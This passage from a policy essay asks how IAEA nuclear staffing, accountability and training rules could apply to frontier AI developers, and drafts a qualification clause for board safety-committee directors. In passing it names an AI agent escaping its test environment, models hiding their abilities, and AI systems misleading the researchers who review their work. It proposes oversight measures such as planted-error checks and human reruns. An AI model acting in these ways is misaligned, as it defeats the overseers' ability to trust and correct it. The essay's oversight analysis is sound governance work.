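*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most developed alternative, an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. A country would get its certificate if its own regulator applied the international minimum standards. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

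This would give the standards force that the IAEA's standards lack. Members could even have to write the import ban into national law to keep their own certificates. Penalties would apply by default, and countries would have to act together to waive them, rather than to impose them as they normally do.

Trager and colleagues contrast their plan with an agency modelled on the IAEA, because national regulators, not international inspectors, would deal with the companies. The IAEA's safeguards do rely on international inspectors, but its safety standards already leave the oversight of companies to national regulators, so the plan resembles the nuclear safety system with trade sanctions added.

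The plan is based partly on civil aviation, which suits rules on people particularly well. The standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization cover pilots' licences, and member countries must recognize one another's licences if these meet the minimum. The plan would be weakest if the United States stayed outside it. The threat of losing market access would be effective against a small country that wants to sell software abroad, but few countries would ban imports that contain American AI.

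Afina and Lewis prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration that approves AI products in stages, and an international body that either gathers evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, or regularly revises its rules, as the International Telecommunication Union does for radio. The union's radio conferences meet only every three or four years, though, which is no faster than the IAEA. Staged approval has more to offer, but somebody inside the company still has to decide whether a product is ready to submit.

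### Which nuclear provisions would transfer

Each of the nuclear rules on managers and staff rests on an assumption about the industry. The IAEA expects SSG-75 to be used mainly for stationary plants with water-cooled reactors, which have produced electricity since the 1950s. AI development has no similarly long-established technology.

| Nuclear provision | What it presupposes | Does AI development supply it? |
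|---|---|---|
| Senior management is accountable | A few identifiable people make the important decisions | Yes |
| The company keeps key competence in-house | Its staff can understand the work that others supply | Less and less, as AI systems do more of the work |
| Key posts need years of experience | Skills stay current for a decade | No |
| Training follows from the tasks of a job | People know the tasks and can tell good performance from bad | For some tasks |
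| Key posts need authorization | One person's mistake can be disastrous, and the criteria hold until the next review | Such posts exist, but the criteria may hold for only a year |
| Independent experts assess the organization | Outsiders know the work, and there are agreed measures of failure | There are a few such outsiders and hardly any agreed measures |

Accountability transfers best because it doesn't depend on the technology. A frontier developer has a chief executive and a board, and it makes a limited number of very large decisions, such as whether to start a training run or release a model. The IAEA's rule on delegation needs to cover AI systems too, and a manager who lets one approve a change should remain as accountable as one who lets a consultant do it. The traceable decision records that Finland requests would also be useful, provided they separate the AI system's recommendations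 from people's decisions.

Accountability is harder to assign after a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone can then run and alter the model and the developer can't recall it. A nuclear licensee, by contrast, stays responsible for its plant until the state releases it from that responsibility. For open models, the developer must therefore be accountable for the decision to publish, and that decision needs stronger evidence to support it.

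Task-based training carries over to AI development for tasks that people can already describe, such as cutting off an AI agent that has got out of its test environment. A developer could replay the logs of a real incident, ask the person on duty to find out what the agent had reached, and time how long it took to revoke the agent's access. It could also run the drill unannounced at night. Experts don't yet agree on what good performance looks like for other tasks, such as judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, so a test of those would measure how far staff agree with whoever wrote it.

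A full analysis of every job, with committees and templates, would be out of date before it was finished. AI developers could usefully keep the order of work, starting from the task, then writing the test, and only then writing the lessons. The IAEA noted in an old guidebook that plant operators had come to consider training based solely on experience inappropriate for nuclear power. Such training is even less appropriate for AI, where there is so little experience to draw on.

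Authorization makes sense for the few people who can start a large training run, switch off a monitoring system or give a model access to the company's servers. The company could grant it, as nuclear plants do in Britain and France. The usual review after two or three years would come too late, so an authorization should lapse after a year, or sooner if a new model substantially changes the job.

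Even with better independent assessors, there are probably too few frontier AI developers to show whether safety culture is related to performance. Morrow and colleagues could test this in nuclear power because the United States had 63 nuclear sites with standard records of shutdowns and inspection findings. They found a correlation of 0.37 between culture and shutdowns in the same year. There are perhaps ten frontier AI developers, and with a sample of ten, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. A link as strong as the one in nuclear power would therefore probably go undetected in AI, even if every company kept perfect records.

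AI developers don't keep comparable records because they haven't agreed on what counts as a failure. The hack of Hugging Face obviously counts, but it's less clear whether a model that ignored an instruction in a test and did no damage should. EDF can count its significant events because rules define them. Ortega (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, recommends that AI developers also decide in advance which events to report. Until they do, assessors can check whether a company followed its own procedures but can't say much about whether it is safer than its competitors.

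### Experience that goes out of date

A nuclear plant manager usually needs ten or more years of experience. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, so nobody can have worked with GPT models for that long before 2028. A rule copied from SSG-75 would limit the choice to people who worked on earlier kinds of machine learning, many of whom come from the AI developers.

The shortage of people will pass. The larger difficulty is that experience goes out of date faster in AI testing than in reactor operation. What a reactor operator learned about a pump in 2016 is still useful in 2026 if the pump is the same. Someone who tested language models in early 2023 learned to write prompts and read the answers. Models that reason at length before answering reached the public in September 2024, and testers now have to examine agents that work for hours with tools and other agents. Some of the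 old knowledge is even harmful, because a tester who remembers what models couldn't do may not check whether they can do it now.

Suppose a developer replaces its main model every four months. A ten-year career then covers thirty models, and someone who takes a year off misses three. Under a rule that measures experience in years, a long-serving employee just back from a year off counts as more experienced than a colleague who joined two years ago and has tested every model since.

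Experience still has value, and AI work has its own equivalents of general plant experience and familiarity with one plant. General skills, such as designing a fair experiment, investigating an accident or telling a chief executive that the launch will have to wait, don't go out of date in four months, and people can learn them in a hospital, an airline or a bank. Familiarity with current models does go out of date, and a company can only establish it by testing people on those models.

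A standard could therefore assess lasting skills and current knowledge separately. For lasting skills, it could look at what a candidate has done in any industry. For current knowledge, it could borrow the American rule that licensed nuclear operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to stay active, which measures how recent their experience is rather than how long. Someone who judges risk reports might similarly have to work through at least one complete report on a current model every quarter.

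Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, reached a similar conclusion about certificates in general. They suggest emphasizing governance criteria of enduring value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting the technical criteria as the technology changes. Sorting criteria into these two groups correctly is difficult. For example, aviation managers have learned to expect parts to fail at known rates, and that skill is a lasting one, but they would be misapplying it if they expected the same of AI models.

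### Judging work that AI systems produce

Under GSR Part 2, a nuclear company must be an informed customer, even when its supplier is another part of the same organization. An AI system that designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it and summarizes the result does much the same job as a contractor, so the developer using it should have the same duty.

The duty becomes more important as these systems do a larger share of the research. A mistake by one contractor affects one pump or one calculation, but if most of a developer's experiments come from copies of one model, they can all have the same blind spot. The checks may have it too, because a company with thousands of results to review will be tempted to have the same model review them. The stakes are also higher when the work is building the next model. Aguirre wants governments to halt this kind of self-improvement. A government that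 allows it has even more reason to ask who understands the results.

It also becomes harder to meet, and the simplest reason is the volume of experiments. Suppose 20 researchers can each properly check two experiments a day, and the AI systems finish 400 a day. The researchers can check a tenth of them. If the systems become twice as fast the next year, the share falls to a twentieth, unless the company hires 20 more researchers who are just as good.

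An AI developer that delegates research to AI systems may also lose skills, as a nuclear plant can when it outsources its design work. Junior researchers who only approve summaries may never learn to judge an experiment. The AI system may also be better at the work than the researchers who check it. A nuclear engineer who reviews a contractor's earthquake calculation usually has much the same education as the person who did it, but a researcher who reviews an argument from a more capable AI system may find every step plausible and still miss an error.

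The worst case is an AI system that misleads its users. Checking the summaries it writes may not reveal this, just as checking documents didn't expose the false ones at the Le Creusot forge. The equivalent of testing the steel is to rerun some of the experiments from the raw data, with people choosing which ones.

A developer could also measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in the work they check. If it plants 50 and the reviewers find 30, they catch about 60 percent. If they also find 12 real errors in the same batch, there were probably about 20, and the reviewers missed about eight. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. They are probably easier, so the reviewers likely missed more than eight. A director could still understand the figure and ask why it had got worse.

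For some work, AI systems can do the checking too, and checking is easier than producing. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof without anyone following each step, and some of the works in Hatz's review recommend formal verification where it is feasible. But nobody has a formal proof that a model won't misuse its access to a company's servers. For claims like that, people have to understand what the test measured and why the result supports the decision, even if they can't reproduce all the work. The IAEA requires roughly the same understanding from a plant that buys a calculation from an outside supplier.

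The in-house rule could therefore apply to AI developers in a narrower form. A developer would keep enough people to set the criteria, choose the samples and rerun the most important tests, and it would not let a model be the only judge of work by a copy of itself. It would also do some research without AI help to keep its people in practice. This takes time, and a company racing its competitors will resist it.

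A regulator should pay attention when a developer reorganizes these people. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge 2026), written in August for the campaign group ControlAI, discusses a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. Shortly before, OpenAI had announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. A developer that dissolves a team doesn't necessarily lose its expertise, because the members may do the same work elsewhere in the company. But the IAEA's requirements would have obliged a nuclear operator to analyse the effect on safety before making such a change.

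### A draft clause for one post

A director on the board's safety committee is a good post to begin with. The EU code for the most capable models already suggests a board committee to oversee risk, and the IAEA has no qualification for directors that one could simply copy. The committee also sits above the executives who want to launch the product. The following draft uses the IAEA's distinction between "shall" and "should":

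> The board of a frontier AI developer shall appoint to its safety committee only people who have shown, in an assessment by someone independent of the developer, that they can judge whether the evidence about a model supports a proposed decision to train, use or release it. The board shall have each member reassessed every year. The assessor should give the candidate the file for a realistic decision, with test results no more than six months old and at least one serious flaw to find. The board should look for occasions, in any industry, when the candidate delayed or stopped something for safety despite real disadvantages, and should not set a minimum number of years of experience. Each member should be able to question a model's testers without managers present, and to order a repeat of any test that the developer's own models designed, ran or graded.

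The requirement contains no technical terms that will go out of date, because the technical content is in the files, which assessors can replace every few months. It covers the use of a model as well as its release, since a developer may use a powerful model in its own research long before customers have access to it.

### Two candidates

Two hypothetical candidates show how the draft would work. Hallam spent 25 years in aviation and ended as head of safety at an airline, where he once grounded 14 aircraft for nine days in the holiday season because of a suspect part. He has never worked in AI. Suri is 31 and has tested models for five years at an outside evaluator. She has never managed more than three people or had the authority to stop anything.

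The assessor gives both of them the same file. In it, a developer wants to release a model that, according to its tests, can't carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. The file has two flaws. The testers gave the model 30 minutes for each attempt, although customers will be able to run it for days, and an earlier version of the same model graded the attempts.

Suri finds both flaws within an hour. The assessor, playing the chief executive, then tells her that a two-week delay would cost $150 million, and she agrees to release the model now and repeat the tests afterwards. Hallam doesn't notice the time limit. But he asks who graded the attempts, learns that no person has looked at any of them, and refuses to approve the release until somebody does, despite the $150 million cost.

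Read literally, the requirement favours Suri, who judged the evidence correctly but made the wrong decision, over Hallam, who made the right decision after seeing only half of the problem. This is a fault in the draft, which requires a director to be able to judge evidence but not to act on that judgement. Only the recommendation on past decisions addresses this, and a company could argue its way around it. A better requirement would read "can judge, *and will decide according to*, the evidence". The assessor would then have to fail Suri and probably ask Hallam to study for a few months and try a new file.

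The committee would be strongest with both of them on it, once each had passed. The draft can't ensure that because it applies to each person separately, so a committee of four people like Suri would comply. The board would need a further recommendation about the mix of members.

A rule based on years of experience would have worked less well. Requiring ten years in a safety-critical industry would admit Hallam and exclude Suri, while requiring three years of testing AI models would admit Suri and exclude Hallam. Neither rule would have shown that he misses time limits or that she gives way under pressure.

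### Gaming the text, and shutting out good people

A company's easiest way around the draft is to choose a lenient assessor. If the developer pays, an assessor who fails its candidates may not get the next contract. A public body could assign assessors at random and set the fee. Coaching is harder to prevent, because consultants would collect old files and teach candidates the usual flaws. Candidates could then pass without being able to spot unfamiliar ones, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did well in exams that left out the accident they later faced. Fresh files would help, but someone would have to keep inventing new kinds of flaws.

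The draft regulates who sits on the expert committee but not what reaches it, so a company could appoint excellent people and still give them no real say. It could call a new model an "update", leave decisions about internal use to executives, or send the committee a 600-page file on the evening before the vote. This would be an example of two common failures of certification that Cihon and colleagues name: companies display the symbol without doing what it stands for, and the programme doesn't achieve its own goals.

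The recommendation on past decisions could exclude some of the best candidates. Former employees of frontier developers may have stopped something important but be barred by a confidentiality agreement from discussing it, so the assessor should be able to hear them in private. Suri, most academics, and most people from countries without a frontier developer never had the authority to stop anything, so they have no such decision to describe. The recommendation will also miss the well-informed people low in the hierarchy whom Silbey had in mind. The board could accept examples of a candidate objecting and being overruled, although these are easier to invent.

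The yearly reassessment will also put off some eminent people who don't want to sit an exam late in their careers. But ten developers with four committee seats each need only 40 directors, so they could fill the seats even if most candidates failed the test.

### Who could issue it

ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC, the network of government AI institutes, or a new agency could plausibly publish such a standard. ISO and IEC, which published ISO/IEC 42001, work through national standards organizations from most of the world, and CEN and CENELEC do the same for Europe. The network of AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China.

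| | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | About three years for a new standard | Strong on management systems, with much of the drafting by company staff | Wide, with the United States and China both taking part | Private certification bodies, if the company hires one |
| CEN and CENELEC | Just over three years from the Commission's request to EN 18286 | Similar | Only in Europe, but with backing in EU law | The AI Office and national authorities, where the law refers to the standard |
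| Network of AI institutes | Possibly months | The strongest on testing models, little on boards | Governments, but only a few of them | None of its own, as the institutes mostly test models by agreement |
| New agency | Years before it could start | It would have to recruit from the companies and institutes | Potentially the widest | Whatever its members agreed to |

Creating a new agency is the slowest option, even if everyone wants one. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, 81 nations approved its statute in October 1956, and it came into being in July 1957 (RSIS, 2023). It did not issue its first guide on staffing nuclear plants for another 22 years. RSIS argues that AI regulation need not take as long if governments do it right, and Trager and colleagues think states could agree on the structure of the organization they propose within six months of a summit. Because the American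 president is opposed, neither timetable looks realistic at the moment.

The advantage of ISO and IEC is that rival countries already work together in them. They also have a standard for bodies that certify individuals, ISO/IEC 17024, which covers the impartiality of examiners, among other things. Their weakness is that AI developers supply many of the experts, and a committee that includes employees of several developers may be reluctant to test the people who will supervise those companies.

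The best arrangement is probably for ISO and IEC to publish the short requirement, which should stay valid for years, and for the AI institutes to write the files and replace them every few months. Two works in Hatz's review suggest a similar division for audits, in which private auditors examine a company's governance under public supervision and public bodies take part directly in the most important tests of models. The institutes would need people who understand boards as well as models, and they would have to keep the files secret from the companies they depend on for access.

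Like the IAEA's standards, these expectations would bind no one until countries wrote them into law. There is some reason to think they would. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, finds that almost all the jurisdictions cover the same subjects in similar terms, drawn from a small set of international texts. An international text on directors could join that set. But the study also finds that the jurisdictions differ in nearly everything else, including which models their rules cover. Of the 17 that define those models, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. A developer could therefore need a qualified safety committee in South Korea but not in a neighbouring country whose law has the same wording. Adoption by the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers have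 their headquarters, would matter far more than adoption by these 20.
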